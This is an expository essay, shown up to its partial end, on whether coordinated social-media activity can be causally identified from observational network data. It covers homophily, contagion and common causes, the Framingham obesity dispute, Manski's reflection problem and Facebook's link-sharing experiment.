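# Can coordination be identified from observational network data?

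## What would it mean to identify coordination, and what else looks like it?

People who study social media often want to know whether a group of accounts is acting on a shared plan. Platforms want to remove propaganda networks, and researchers want to count and describe them. Both usually rely on observational data, which are records of who is linked to whom and who did what, collected without intervening. But connected accounts tend to act alike even without a plan. Whether the records can show that a plan is the reason is a question for causal inference, the branch of statistics that distinguishes causes from associations.

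A few hundred accounts might post the same message within minutes of one another. *Welcome To The Battle Of The Bots*, from Canada's Social Media Lab research group, describes a roughly similar case in which more than 200 accounts, most of them under two months old, pasted text in support of the politician Pierre Poilievre. The researchers judged the accounts to be bots (automated accounts) and the effort amateurish.

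Identical tweets about the actor known as The Rock, by contrast, came from a joke, according to the Daily Dot. One account posted a complaint about him, the creator of a popular account repeated the wording to nearly 235,000 followers, and the followers copied it for fun. Many accounts, including the creator's, were locked for suspicious activity.

Some cases mix signs of coordination with sharing by real people. During the 2019 impeachment hearings, a phrase about Donald Trump having a mandate to fire people like the witnesses spread quickly on Twitter, and BuzzFeed News counted at least 7,320 tweets and retweets containing it in the first 45 minutes. Eighty-three accounts had posted it more than ten times each, which is odd, but many of the people sharing it were real, including Donald Trump Jr. Twitter said only that it was looking into the matter.

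A list of the posts, with names and times, would look much the same in all three cases. Account histories help a little. The British fact-checker Full Fact used them to assess another pasted message in *It seems unlikely the accounts resharing a viral post about the UK*, noting that the accounts were created at different times and had previously tweeted about different things. That is a reasonable argument against a crude bot network, but a weaker one against an operator who takes some care.

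### What the records hold and leave out

*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 papers, describes each action by its type (a post, a repost, a new friendship), target, content and timestamp. Outside researchers have little data beyond these and the ties, meaning who follows or befriends whom.

The records don't show who the account's owner is, what the owner cares about, what the owner had read before posting, or whether anybody told the owner to post. Mannocci and colleagues break coordination into actors, actions and intent, and they observe that actions are visible while intent is typically unknown and often deliberately hidden. Detection methods therefore mostly work from actions, although a claim of coordination is largely a claim about intent.

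### Reasons to jump off a bridge

Shalizi and Thomas (2010) begin *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* with a question parents ask their children: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? They list six reasons a boy named Ian might say yes.

1. Joey's example inspired him (social contagion).
2. Joey gave him a parasite that suppresses the fear of falling (biological contagion).
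3. The two are friends because both enjoy jumping off bridges (manifest homophily).
4. They met in a thrill-seekers' club with a public membership list (secondary homophily, on a different trait that is still on record).
5. They became friends over roller coasters, and a taste for thrills that nobody recorded lies behind both the roller coasters and the jumping (latent homophily).
6. The bridge is collapsing under both of them, as the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did in November 1940, and a jump offers the better odds (common external causation).

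Social contagion, or peer influence, means that one actor's behaviour causes a connected actor's later behaviour. The joke about The Rock spread this way.

Homophily is the tendency of similar actors to form ties. If the shared trait is in the data, a researcher can at least compare people who match on it. Homophily is latent when the trait is missing from the data, and the researcher may not know which trait to look for. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because injuries have recently ended their careers as competitive runners. Pat puts on weight within a few months and Lee somewhat later. To anyone who doesn't know about the injuries, weight gain seems to have passed from Pat to Lee.

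A common external cause is an event or condition outside the pair that affects both actors. Online, it might be breaking news or a feed algorithm that shows many people the same post on the same morning. In Ogburn's example, Cam and Sam move to a neighbourhood where fast-food restaurants replace the grocery store and the gym. Cam is affected at once and Sam not until winter, so the effect again appears to spread from one friend to the other. This explanation can overlap with homophily, as it would if Cam and Sam became friends because they were neighbours.

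This ambiguity arises in real investigations. DFRLab's *Amid the crisis in Bolivia, a Twitter flood of coup denial* examined accounts that posted the same message after President Evo Morales resigned on 10 November 2019. Seventy-seven of the accounts in its data were created the next day. Someone opening fake accounts in bulk would produce a spike like that, but so would a national crisis that led many Bolivians to join Twitter for the first time.

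Coordination would add a seventh answer to the list of six, that somebody told Ian and Joey to jump at noon or that the two agreed on it the night before. Coordination here means that several actors follow a shared plan or a single director, whether or not a researcher can see them communicate.

These causes call for different interventions. Shalizi and Thomas point out that restraining Joey makes Ian less likely to jump if there is contagion, but has no effect on Ian otherwise. If the bridge is collapsing, one has to fix the bridge, and if a director gave the order, one has to stop the director. Restraining Joey would therefore distinguish contagion from the collapsing bridge, but not the collapsing bridge from the director, because Ian jumps regardless in both of those cases.

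### Coordination, deception and mere similarity

The platforms' own term, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, is narrower. Facebook introduced it in 2018, and *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) describes it as a joint effort by several accounts or Pages "to mislead people about who they are and what they're doing". Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, covers networks of inauthentic accounts "controlled by the same individual or individuals". The term therefore requires a plan and a deception, and the data don't directly record either.

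*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as separate properties. Activists may coordinate openly, and one person with a fake account can deceive others without coordinating with anyone. In June 2020 teenagers on TikTok organised a mass booking of seats for a Trump rally in Tulsa and then stayed away. Mannocci and colleagues report that Facebook's head of security would not have acted on this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, since it involved no fake accounts and no attempt to mislead Facebook users.

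Academic definitions, by contrast, often don't require a plan. Mannocci and colleagues' survey includes definitions such as "unexpected, suspicious, or exceptional similarity" between users and a "surprising lack of independence". If coordination just means unusual similarity, then the data can reveal it, and the fans copying a joke about The Rock were coordinating. Mannocci and colleagues accept something close to this, since they count viral trends, in which people see and imitate one another, as "non-orchestrated" coordination. This is a legitimate use of the word, but it is a poor fit for public accusations because a reader who hears that a network was coordinated will assume that someone was running it.

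An episode from August 2026 shows why it helps to keep these things separate. X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which were posting about American data centres in what X called a legitimate debate. It named no accounts. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Clemson University researcher Darren Linvill searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts with zero engagement. The plan may well have been real, but with influence close to nil. Several of the posts linked to local coverage of an electricity auction that had cleared at its price cap, news that would also prompt ordinary ratepayers to post without any plan.

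### What identification means

Statisticians have an exact way of asking whether data could ever settle a question. Shalizi and Thomas put it as follows. Let $M$ be the causal process that generated the data, out of some set of processes that the researcher considers possible. Let $P(M)$ be the probability distribution of everything the researcher gets to observe when $M$ is at work, and let $\theta(M)$ be the quantity of interest. Then $\theta$ is identifiable if, for any two processes $M$ and $M'$ in the set,

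$$\theta(M) \neq \theta(M') \implies P(M) \neq P(M').$$

In words: if two processes differ in the quantity, they must also differ in what they lead the researcher to see.

In an invented example, two accounts either post or stay silent in each hour. In process $M$, a director tells both to post in one randomly chosen hour out of ten. In process $M'$ there is no director, but a news story breaks in one hour out of ten, also chosen at random, and both owners post about it. Let $\theta$ be 1 if a director exists and 0 if not. Under either process, both accounts post in 10 percent of hours and neither posts in the other 90 percent. Because the two processes have different values of $\theta$ but produce the same distribution of records, $\theta$ is not identifiable, however many hours are recorded.

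Having too little data is a different problem from a lack of identification, because more data can fix it. Suppose the question is whether the accounts post together in 10 percent of hours or in 11 percent. With 50 hours of data, the expected counts are 5 and 5.5, which are too close to tell apart. With 50,000 hours, they are 5,000 and 5,500, and chance typically moves them by only about 70, so the data can settle the question. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, trace the distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined "identifiability" in 1949 for the limits that remain "even from an infinite number of observations".

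Network data suffer from both problems, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. Accounts that move together carry overlapping information, so a thousand of them are worth fewer than a thousand independent ones. For estimating an average, Ogburn gives the effective sample size as

$$\frac{n}{1 + b_n/\sigma^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of accounts, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome and $b_n$ is the sum of the covariances between different accounts, divided by $n$. If each of 1,000 accounts has a correlation of 0.5 with 18 others and none with the rest, $b_n/\sigma^2$ is 9 and the thousand accounts are worth a hundred. That is a real loss, and ten times as many accounts with the same pattern of ties would make it good. No number of accounts would reveal whether the director in the invented example exists.

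A researcher can address non-identification by observing more or by ruling out some processes by assumption. If the researcher also logs the news, for example, hours in which both accounts post and nothing has happened will point towards a director. In practice the two approaches go together, because the news log helps only if the director does not always wait for a news story before giving the order. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, note that such assumptions typically cannot be fully tested statistically, so the case for them has to come from theory or other evidence. Where the assumptions are too weak to give a single answer, a researcher can still report what Basse and Bojinov call the identification region, the set of all values compatible with the data and the assumptions. In the invented example that region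 is {0, 1}, so the data rule out neither value.

Identifiability does not guarantee successful estimation either. *Computational Identifiability* and similar work criticise the standard notion for ignoring the limits of real samples, and *What can be estimated?* (2019) makes the related point that a quantity can be formally identifiable but impossible to estimate usefully.

### One drawing, two kinds of trap

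A causal graph shows each variable as a dot and draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. In this example, Joey posts on Monday and Ian, who follows Joey, posts on Tuesday. Contagion, if there is any, is an arrow from Joey's post to Ian's. Each person's lasting traits have an arrow to that person's post. Both sets of traits also have arrows to the tie, the fact that Ian follows Joey, because people choose whom to follow partly based on their own traits and the other person's. This is a simplified version of the graph that Shalizi and Thomas use. An outside event can be added as another dot, with arrows to both posts.

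The outside event is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the supposed cause and the outcome and so creates an association between them. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, illustrate this with an invented study in which people with healthy gums own more bookshelves. Bookshelves don't affect gums, but wealth and education make people more likely both to own bookshelves and to see a dentist. Researchers can remove a confounder's effect by holding it fixed, for instance by comparing people of equal wealth, but only if it was measured.

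The tie is a collider, a variable that two others cause, and here holding it fixed *creates* the problem. Say that half of all users are thrill-seekers and that people follow only their own kind. Pick two users at random, and Joey's type reveals nothing about Ian's. Pick two users who are linked, and Joey's type reveals Ian's with certainty. Joey's post is then a clue to Joey's traits, which are a clue to Ian's traits, which help to predict Ian's post, all without any arrow between the posts. Anyone who studies only linked pairs has selected on the collider. (From this Shalizi and Thomas prove that nobody can separate contagion from latent homophily in observational data without strong assumptions.)

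### A director is a common cause

In the drawing, a director who instructs both accounts is a dot with one arrow to Joey's post and another to Ian's. The drawing already has that dot, labelled "outside event". *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) describes campaigns of fake grassroots support in similar terms, with an organiser issuing central instructions and many accounts changing what they do at the same time.

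Directors can also imitate the other causes. If an operator tells a set of accounts to follow one another so that they look popular, belonging to the operator is an unrecorded trait that explains both the ties and the posts, as in latent homophily. If the operator tells every account to repost whatever a lead account posts, the lead account's behaviour does cause the others' later behaviour, and suspending it would stop their reposts. This case therefore meets the definition of social contagion while also being coordination.

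This follows from the definitions alone. It means coordination has the same causal structure as any other common cause, so detecting it requires telling one common cause from others. Evidence that two accounts are not independent, or even that they share a cause, does not show whether an operator coordinated them or both reacted to the morning's news.

Different common causes leave different patterns, and Schoch and colleagues use this to identify coordination. They argue that hired posters cut corners by pasting identical text within a short time window, whereas members of a real movement pick up messages from friends and vary them, so the message spreads in a slower cascade. This assumption is sensible when the hired posters are poorly motivated. It narrows the set of possible processes, in the sense defined above, by excluding directors who stagger and reword the posts.

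A difference in reach may be more useful. A public event also affects people outside the suspected group, while an instruction affects only those who received it, so one can check whether ordinary accounts that had the same chance to see the event also responded. But some innocent common causes are narrow too. A newsletter that asks its three hundred subscribers to post a ready-made sentence at noon will affect them and hardly anyone else, just as an operator with three hundred accounts would.

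## Why can observational data not separate influence, similarity and shared causes?

Accounts run by one operator, subscribers to the same newsletter, friends who imitate one another and friends who share a hobby can all leave the same records. A numerical example shows how exact the match can be.

### Four worlds with one table

Suppose a researcher collects many linked pairs of accounts, picks one day at random for each pair, and notes whether each account posted about some topic that day. Call the accounts in a pair i and j, and write Y = 1 for an account that posted and Y = 0 for one that stayed silent. Half of the accounts posted, and linked accounts tended to match:

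$$P(Y_i=1\mid Y_j=1)=0.68,\qquad P(Y_i=1\mid Y_j=0)=0.32.$$

So an account was about twice as likely to post if its partner had. At least four quite different worlds would produce these numbers.

- In the trait world, people link up only with their own kind. Half of the pairs are two enthusiasts, who each post with probability 0.8. The rest are two people with little interest, who each post with probability 0.2.
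- In the news world, a relevant story breaks on half of all days. Both owners see it, and each posts with probability 0.8 on those days and 0.2 on the others.
- In the operator world, somebody runs both accounts through hired hands and tosses a coin every morning. On heads, the order goes out to post. The hands are sloppy, so each account posts with probability 0.8 after an order and 0.2 without one.
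- In the copying world, j's owner posts on a random half of days. Later in the day, i's owner does whatever j's owner did with probability 0.36, and otherwise flips a coin.

A hidden fair coin drives the trait, news and operator worlds. Both accounts post with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on heads and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 on tails, for an average of 0.34. Since j posts half the time, i posts in 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68 of the cases in which j does. In the copying world, the same probability is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. The 0.32 is calculated the same way.

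The worlds come apart only when somebody intervenes. The table gives the probability that i posts.

| World | Nobody intervenes | Platform suspends j | Platform removes the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| News | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Operator | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Copying | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

Suspending j changes what i does only in the world where i copies j, and removing the operator has an effect only in the world that has one.

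Other worlds besides these four give the same table. In one, the hidden coin is weaker (0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.8 and 0.2) and i copies j about 24 percent of the time. In another, j follows the hidden coin exactly, while i does the opposite of j 32 percent of the time and follows the coin otherwise. Suspending j in that world would raise i's posting rate from 0.50 to 0.66, so the records don't determine even whether j's influence is positive or negative.

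Following each pair for a year would identify the trait world, at least in the simple form above. Each pair there has its own steady posting rate, 0.8 or 0.2, and i is no more likely to post on days when j posts than on other days. This works only if the trait acts steadily. If the enthusiasts are football fans who post on match days, the posting of both members of a pair will rise and fall together, just as it does in the news world.

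A year of records cannot separate the news, operator and copying worlds, because in all three each day is a fresh draw from the same table. In the copying world i always posts after j, so finer timestamps would help if the order were random in the other two. But i could also always post after j in those worlds, because i's owner reads the news in the evening or because an operator staggers the accounts. Watching bystanders can separate public news from a private order, as the previous section explained, but identifying the world from records alone requires a record of the hidden coin itself, such as the operator's messages.

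### The graph and the proof

Shalizi and Thomas prove a general version of this for influence and latent homophily. In their notation, $X_i$ is person i's lasting, unrecorded traits, $A_{ij}$ is 1 if i counts j as a friend and 0 if not, and $Y_i(t)$ is what i does at time t. Their graph has the arrows described in the previous section, from each person's traits to that person's behaviour and to the tie. It also has an arrow from $Y_i(t-1)$ to $Y_i(t)$, because people have habits. The aim is to measure contagion, which is the arrow from $Y_j(t-1)$ to $Y_i(t)$.

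Graphs like this come with a rule for working out which variables will be associated. One traces every path between two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point. A path carries association unless something blocks it. Holding a common cause or an intermediate step fixed blocks the path, whereas a collider blocks it until somebody holds the collider fixed. The path that causes the trouble is

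$$Y_j(t-1)\leftarrow X_j\rightarrow A_{ij}\leftarrow X_i\rightarrow Y_i(t).$$

The tie $A_{ij}$ is a collider on the path, and a study of friends holds it fixed at 1, which opens the path. Holding either $X_j$ or $X_i$ fixed would block it, but neither was recorded. As a result, $Y_j(t-1)$ predicts $Y_i(t)$ whether or not there is contagion, and the researcher cannot tell how much of the association comes from contagion and how much from this path.

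For linear relations between normally distributed variables, Shalizi and Thomas show that the spurious part is the product of three strengths: how closely j's behaviour follows j's trait, how alike friends' traits are, and how closely i's behaviour follows i's trait. In the trait world, the correlation between trait and behaviour is 0.6 and friends' traits match perfectly, so the product is 0.6 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.36. This is both the correlation in the table and the copying rate that would produce it. Since nobody observes the three strengths, they can be set to match any coefficient a researcher might find.

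The obvious remedies, such as using the order of the posts, fail. Time order rules out that i's later post caused j's earlier one, but the traits existed before both posts and could still explain them.

Controlling for past behaviour does not fully separate similarity from influence, because past behaviour is an imperfect measure of the trait that makes friends alike. In the trait world, among people who posted yesterday, a person posts today with probability 0.76 if their friend also posted yesterday and 0.50 if the friend did not, even though nobody influences anybody. The friend's behaviour is still evidence about the person's own trait, since the odds that the pair are enthusiasts are 16 to 1 if both posted and even if only one did.

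Adding more history improves the stand-in. Among pairs in which both people also posted the day before yesterday, the gap narrows to 0.80 against 0.76, which illustrates how a long record exposes a steady trait. But in the proof, the trait can act differently at different times, as an old injury may affect somebody's weight only after a year. Ogburn adds that similarity also affects how strong friendships are and how long they last, and past outcomes capture neither.

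Data on a third person don't help either. If k is a friend of i but not of j, nothing recorded about k closes the open path between j's behaviour and i's. Data on k can help only if the researcher can assume something extra about k, for instance that i chose j and k for the same reasons but that k has no influence on i.

According to Shalizi and Thomas, recording either the traits that drive behaviour or the traits that drive friendship would solve the problem, since each would close the path. They add that very strict assumptions about the mathematical form of the relations might also suffice, but they found none that did, and linearity is not enough. For social media accounts, X might include who runs the account, which an operator hides.

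### The dispute over obesity

The debate over whether obesity spreads between friends has tested these ideas harder than any other. Christakis and Fowler (2007), in *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years*, used data from the Framingham Heart Study, which had followed residents of a Massachusetts town and their children for decades. To keep track of participants, staff had asked each one to name a close friend who would know where to find them. Many of these friends were also in the study, so Christakis and Fowler could use the tracking sheets to build a network of 12,067 people, observed between 1971 and 2003.

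Obese people clustered in this network. Someone directly connected to an obese person was about 45 percent more likely to be obese than expected by chance, and the excess was about 20 percent at two steps and 10 percent at three. Influence, similarity and shared causes could each produce this clustering, so Christakis and Fowler fitted a regression, an equation that predicted whether a person was obese at one examination from the person's own obesity at the previous examination, the friend's obesity at both examinations, and the person's age, sex and education.

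When a person named someone as a friend and that friend became obese, the person's own chance of becoming obese rose by 57 percent (95 percent confidence interval 6 to 123). If each had named the other, it rose by 171 percent (59 to 326). If only the friend had named the person, there was no detectable relationship. The increase was 40 percent for siblings and 37 percent for spouses, and there was none for next-door neighbours.

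Christakis and Fowler based their main argument on one-way friendships. If a new fast-food restaurant made both friends gain weight, it would do so no matter who had named whom. But people may well imitate those they esteem, and naming someone as a friend is a sign of esteem, so influence should run from the named friend to the namer and not back. This is the pattern in the data. They argued that including the friend's earlier weight controlled for homophily. They also noted that friends living hundreds of miles away mattered as much as friends nearby.

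The distance result is evidence against local restaurants as the explanation, but it is weaker evidence against latent homophily, because people can share a trait at any distance. The friend's earlier weight is an imperfect stand-in for that trait, just as yesterday's post was in the trait world.

Shalizi and Thomas challenged the argument from one-way friendships with a simulation of 400 people, each with a hidden trait between 0 and 1. People with similar traits were more likely to be acquainted, and each person named one acquaintance as a friend, with a preference for those near the middle of the range. An outcome, which could stand for weight, started at a level that depended nonlinearly on the trait and then grew faster in people with higher trait values. The simulation included no influence between people. Shalizi and Thomas then regressed each person's final outcome on the earlier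 outcomes of the friend that person had named and of the people who had named that person.

They repeated this 5,000 times. If one-way friendships were a reliable test, the difference between the two coefficients would be positive in about half the runs, but it was positive in about 77 percent. People had named friends whose trait values were closer to the middle of the range than their own, so those named differed systematically from those who named them. The trait's relation to the outcome also varied across its range. Those two conditions are enough to produce an asymmetry.

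Ogburn gives a more everyday version with Pat and Lee, the injured runners from the previous section. Pat names Lee because Lee is the only other injured runner Pat knows. Lee belongs to a support group and names Lou, who has the same injury as Lee. Lee is the person most like Pat among Pat's acquaintances, but Pat is not the person most like Lee among Lee's. Similarity can therefore be stronger in one direction even without any influence.

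In 4,010 of the simulation's 5,000 runs, the estimated coefficient for the named friend was negative, so a regression would have suggested that people become less like their friends. The simulation shows that an asymmetry is not proof of influence, but it does not reproduce the positive association in Framingham and so does not explain it.

In *Social Contagion Theory*, a later review of their own work, Christakis and Fowler answer that the two conditions are unlikely to hold to any large extent in real social networks, and that nobody has shown how big the resulting bias would be. This is reasonable, but it relies on judgement about traits that nobody measured. They also concede that the confidence intervals for the different kinds of friendship overlap in most of their studies, but they are impressed that the same ordering recurs for many behaviours and in more than one data set. The repetition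 makes chance a poor explanation, but a bias in how people name friends would also repeat.

*Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?* (Zachrison, Iwashyna and colleagues, 2016) offered another reply, based on a simulation. It applied the Framingham type of regression to artificial groups of people who gained weight over time, with or without influence and with or without homophily. The regression detected influence in every run that had it. In runs without influence, it falsely detected influence about 9 percent of the time, where 5 percent would be expected, and homophily barely changed this rate.

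The regression can therefore work well, but the simulated people chose friends by weight, which the regression includes. The harder case is when people choose friends by a trait it omits. Christakis and Fowler report that earlier work by Iwashyna and colleagues also got good results when friendships were based on an unrecorded trait. The regression was also nearly useless for detecting homophily, so its coefficient on a friend's earlier weight is a poor guide to how much homophily there is. When influence was absent, the regression indicated homophily in 9.5 percent of the runs that had it. When influence was present, it indicated homophily in every run, including those that had none.

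### Catching acne from a friend

One way to test a method for detecting contagion is to apply it to something that friends presumably cannot pass on. If it reports contagion there as well, it is picking up something else. *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches* (Cohen-Cole and Fletcher, 2008) applied this test to between 4,300 and 5,400 American adolescents in a national survey known as Add Health, each of whom had named a friend who was also in the survey.

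Cohen-Cole and Fletcher found that adolescents had 1.62 times the odds of having acne if a friend had it (95 percent confidence interval 0.91 to 2.89), and 1.47 times the odds of having headaches if a friend had them (0.93 to 2.33). Each additional inch in a friend's height was associated with about 0.18 of an inch in the adolescent's own height (0.15 to 0.26). After adjustment for the environment the friends shared, all three associations were smaller and not statistically significant.

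Christakis and Fowler object that the results for acne and headaches were not significant. That is correct by the usual 5 percent standard, since both intervals include 1, the value for no association. They add that acne and headaches might spread a little between friends. The survey relied on adolescents' own reports, and a girl may report a few pimples as acne because her friend calls them that. Friends may also pass on a habit of complaining about headaches, or a remedy.

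Christakis and Fowler's reply is weaker for height, where the interval is narrow and well away from zero. They point out that exercise, nutrition and smoking affect growth, and that friends may share these. If so, friends' heights are related through a shared cause or through contagion in smoking, and neither means that one friend's height affects the other's. Yet the height coefficient would imply such an effect if we interpreted it the way the obesity study interprets its own.

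The two sides also disagreed about obesity in the same survey. Cohen-Cole and Fletcher had argued in a separate paper that shared surroundings could account for its apparent spread. Fowler and Christakis (2008), in *Estimating peer effects on health in social networks*, answered that the Framingham estimates lay within the confidence intervals of all five of their critics' analyses. They were right that failing to rule out a zero effect is not evidence that the effect is zero. In their own reanalysis, the coefficient was 0.033 for the body-mass index of a friend the person had named (p = 0.02) and 0.002 for that of someone who had named the person (p = 0.90). They took this as further support for influence in one direction.

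But the difference between a significant estimate and an insignificant one is not necessarily significant. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.014. If the two are roughly independent, their difference of 0.031 has a standard error of about 0.02. A gap of about one and a half standard errors is weak evidence for a causal argument, even without considering latent homophily.

How much the acne test counts against the regression depends partly on the size of the associations. Christakis and Fowler cite an analysis by VanderWeele, who asked how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain each association away. It would have to be fairly strong for obesity and for giving up smoking, but a weak one would be enough for acne, headaches and height. It is therefore unfair to say that the regression makes everything look equally contagious. The Framingham records cannot show whether a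 factor strong enough to explain the obesity association exists.

### When copying looks like character

Similarity can look like influence, but Shalizi and Thomas show that influence alone can also make it look as though people's traits determine their choices.

Their model gives each person a fixed trait, 0 or 1, and a choice between two options, say red and black. People are more likely to have ties with others who have the same trait value. Each person's first choice is a coin flip, unrelated to the trait. At each step after that, a randomly chosen person copies the current choice of one of their neighbours, also chosen at random, or very occasionally takes the opposite. The trait never directly affects anyone's choice.

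After 3,000 such steps, one type visibly favoured one choice. When Shalizi and Thomas regressed choice on type at various points, they found a statistically significant association that later became significant in the opposite direction. In a comparison network with the same average number of ties but no homophily, the association was much weaker. Homophily strengthens the association because copying makes neighbours alike and neighbours tend to be of the same type, so a person's type partly indicates whom that person has been copying.

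In the model, type predicts that the two groups will differ but not which group will choose what. A researcher who took one snapshot would probably find a plausible explanation for why type 1 prefers red, but it would be wrong. A snapshot at another moment might have led the researcher to explain the opposite preference.

The same thing could easily happen online. Suppose that two political camps react to an event, two equally good hashtags are available, and members mostly follow their own side. Through copying alone, each camp could settle on its own hashtag, and an outsider might conclude that each had received a different script. Shalizi and Thomas argue more generally that if any two of homophily, contagion and the effect of a person's own traits are at work, the third will seem to be there too.

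### The reflection problem

Researchers often know which group each person belongs to but not who follows whom. The economist Charles Manski studied the problem of determining, in this case, whether people's behaviour depends on the average behaviour of their group. He called it the reflection problem because someone who sees a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment cannot tell from the movements alone which is driving the other.

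Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, sets it out with what economists call the linear-in-means model. Let y be the number of posts about an election that a forum user writes in a week, x some feature of the forum, such as its size, and z the user's own interest in politics. The expected number of posts is

$$E(y\mid x,z)=\alpha+\beta\,E(y\mid x)+\gamma\,E(z\mid x)+(\delta_1+\delta_2)\,x+\eta z.$$

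Here $E(y\mid x)$ is the average number of posts in the forum and $E(z\mid x)$ is the average interest. The coefficients have these meanings:

- β is social contagion: users post more because the others post more.
- γ is the effect of being among interested people, whatever those people post.
- $\delta_1$ is the effect of the forum itself, and an organiser who told the whole forum to post would come in here.
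- $\delta_2$ is unrecorded similarity among the people who join such a forum.
- η is the effect of the user's own interest.

Since $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ both multiply x in the equation, the data can identify at most their sum, δ. In this model, nobody can distinguish an order to the whole forum from a taste its members happen to share.

The other problem appears on averaging both sides over all members of a forum. The user's own z then becomes the average $E(z\mid x)$, and the equation reads

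$$E(y\mid x)=\alpha+\beta\,E(y\mid x)+(\gamma+\eta)\,E(z\mid x)+\delta x.$$

The group mean now stands on both sides. As long as β is not 1, one can solve for it:

$$E(y\mid x)=\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+\frac{\gamma+\eta}{1-\beta}\,E(z\mid x)+\frac{\delta}{1-\beta}\,x.$$

So the average behaviour of a forum is a constant plus multiples of $E(z\mid x)$ and x, both of which are in the original equation anyway. It does not vary in any way of its own that could reveal β. Putting the solution back into the original equation gives the relationship that a researcher can actually estimate:

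$$E(y\mid x,z)=\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+\frac{\gamma+\beta\eta}{1-\beta}\,E(z\mid x)+\frac{\delta}{1-\beta}\,x+\eta z.$$

This equation has four coefficients but five unknowns, even after merging the two deltas. The researcher learns η, but not α, β, γ or δ separately.

If the four estimates are 1, 1, 0.5 and 1, they could reflect strong contagion (β = 0.5, γ = 0, α = 0.5, δ = 0.25) or no contagion (β = 0, γ = 1, α = 1, δ = 0.5). With η = 1, both sets of parameters reproduce the estimates exactly. But if a campaign directly persuaded every member to write one fewer post per week, the forum's average would fall by one post without contagion and by two with β = 0.5, because members would also respond to one another's restraint.

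The data can still show that some kind of social effect is present, because a nonzero coefficient on $E(z\mid x)$ means that β or γ is nonzero. This test fails if average interest is the same in every forum or changes linearly with x, because the coefficients then can't be estimated separately. Researchers usually estimate β by assuming that γ and both deltas are zero, which rules out by assumption the other effects they want to distinguish it from.

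Modeling people as responding to what their group did last week, instead of this week, may help a little. If the forum has settled into a stable pattern, last week's average equals this week's and the problem is unchanged. If it has not, the lag adds information, but only if influence really takes a week. Manski remarks that studies typically offer no evidence for the timing they assume. Some choose a lag of a few years and others a whole generation.

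Detailed network data may also help, because people no longer share one group average, and the traits of friends of friends can sometimes serve as instruments (variables that affect a person only through the friend's behaviour). Shalizi and Thomas's proof still applies if people formed ties partly because of unobserved similarities (latent homophily).

Manski adds that the researcher may not know what the relevant groups are. Suppose the data cover pupils' achievement, ability and ethnicity. If the researcher defines groups by ability and ethnicity together, a pupil's own ability adds nothing to what the group already predicts. The equation then fits with β = 1 and every other coefficient at zero, as if pupils merely mirrored their group. If the researcher defines groups by ethnicity alone and lets ability and ethnicity both affect pupils directly, the same data can fit with no group influence.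 An analyst of social media who groups accounts by how alike they behave, and then finds that members behave like their group, has much the same problem.

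## How much can statistical adjustment recover?

Researchers who cannot identify influence exactly may still estimate it closely if their data capture most of what makes friends alike. Checking how close the estimate is requires knowing the true effect, which usually takes an experiment on the same people and the same behaviour. Facebook ran such an experiment on the sharing of web links.

### Checking the estimates against an experiment

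Facebook's News Feed shows users the links that their friends have shared. *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion* (2012) describes an experiment in which Facebook randomly picked a small percentage of user-and-link combinations. If it picked Ana and a certain article, it left any story about a friend sharing that article out of her feed and recorded that it had done so. Ana could still find the article elsewhere and share it. Having similar tastes to a friend, or getting an email from one, would have the same effect on the picked and unpicked combinations, so any difference in sharing between them comes from the feed.

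Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, analysed 220 million observations from this experiment. Users who saw that a friend had shared a link shared it themselves 0.130 percent of the time, compared with 0.019 percent for users whose feed withheld the story. The relative risk, the ratio of these two probabilities, was 6.8 (95 percent confidence interval 6.5 to 7.0).

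Eckles and Bakshy then analyzed the data as a researcher without an experiment would have to. They excluded the users whose feeds had withheld a friend's post of the link, and compared the exposed users with 677 million observations in which the user had never been due to see such a post. Exposure now seemed to make sharing 28.5 times as likely, an overestimate of 320 percent. Because of homophily, the exposed users were more likely than the unexposed users to be interested in what their friends' links were about, so the unexposed users' behavior was a poor estimate of what the exposed users would have done without exposure.

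The error looks smaller when the effect is measured as a difference between percentages. The naive analysis gives 0.126 points and the experiment gives 0.111. But the error could not have been much larger, because people rarely share a link without having seen a friend share it. Attributing every share to influence would have given 0.130.

To improve the comparison, Eckles and Bakshy used propensity score stratification, which groups people by their predicted chance of exposure. For each website, a model used people's recorded characteristics to predict their chance of seeing a friend share a given link from that site. Eckles and Bakshy then measured how often the unexposed people in each group shared the link and averaged these rates, weighting each group by its number of exposed people.

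In an invented example, a model divides people into two groups, those likely to be exposed and those unlikely to be. Among unexposed people, the likely group shares a link 20 times in 100,000 and the unlikely group 2 times in 100,000. Nine in ten unexposed people are in the unlikely group, so their plain average is 3.8 per 100,000. Nine in ten exposed people are in the likely group, so weighting the unexposed rates to match gives 18.2. The method gives the right answer if, among people with the same predicted chance of exposure, actual exposure is unrelated to how much they would have shared without it.

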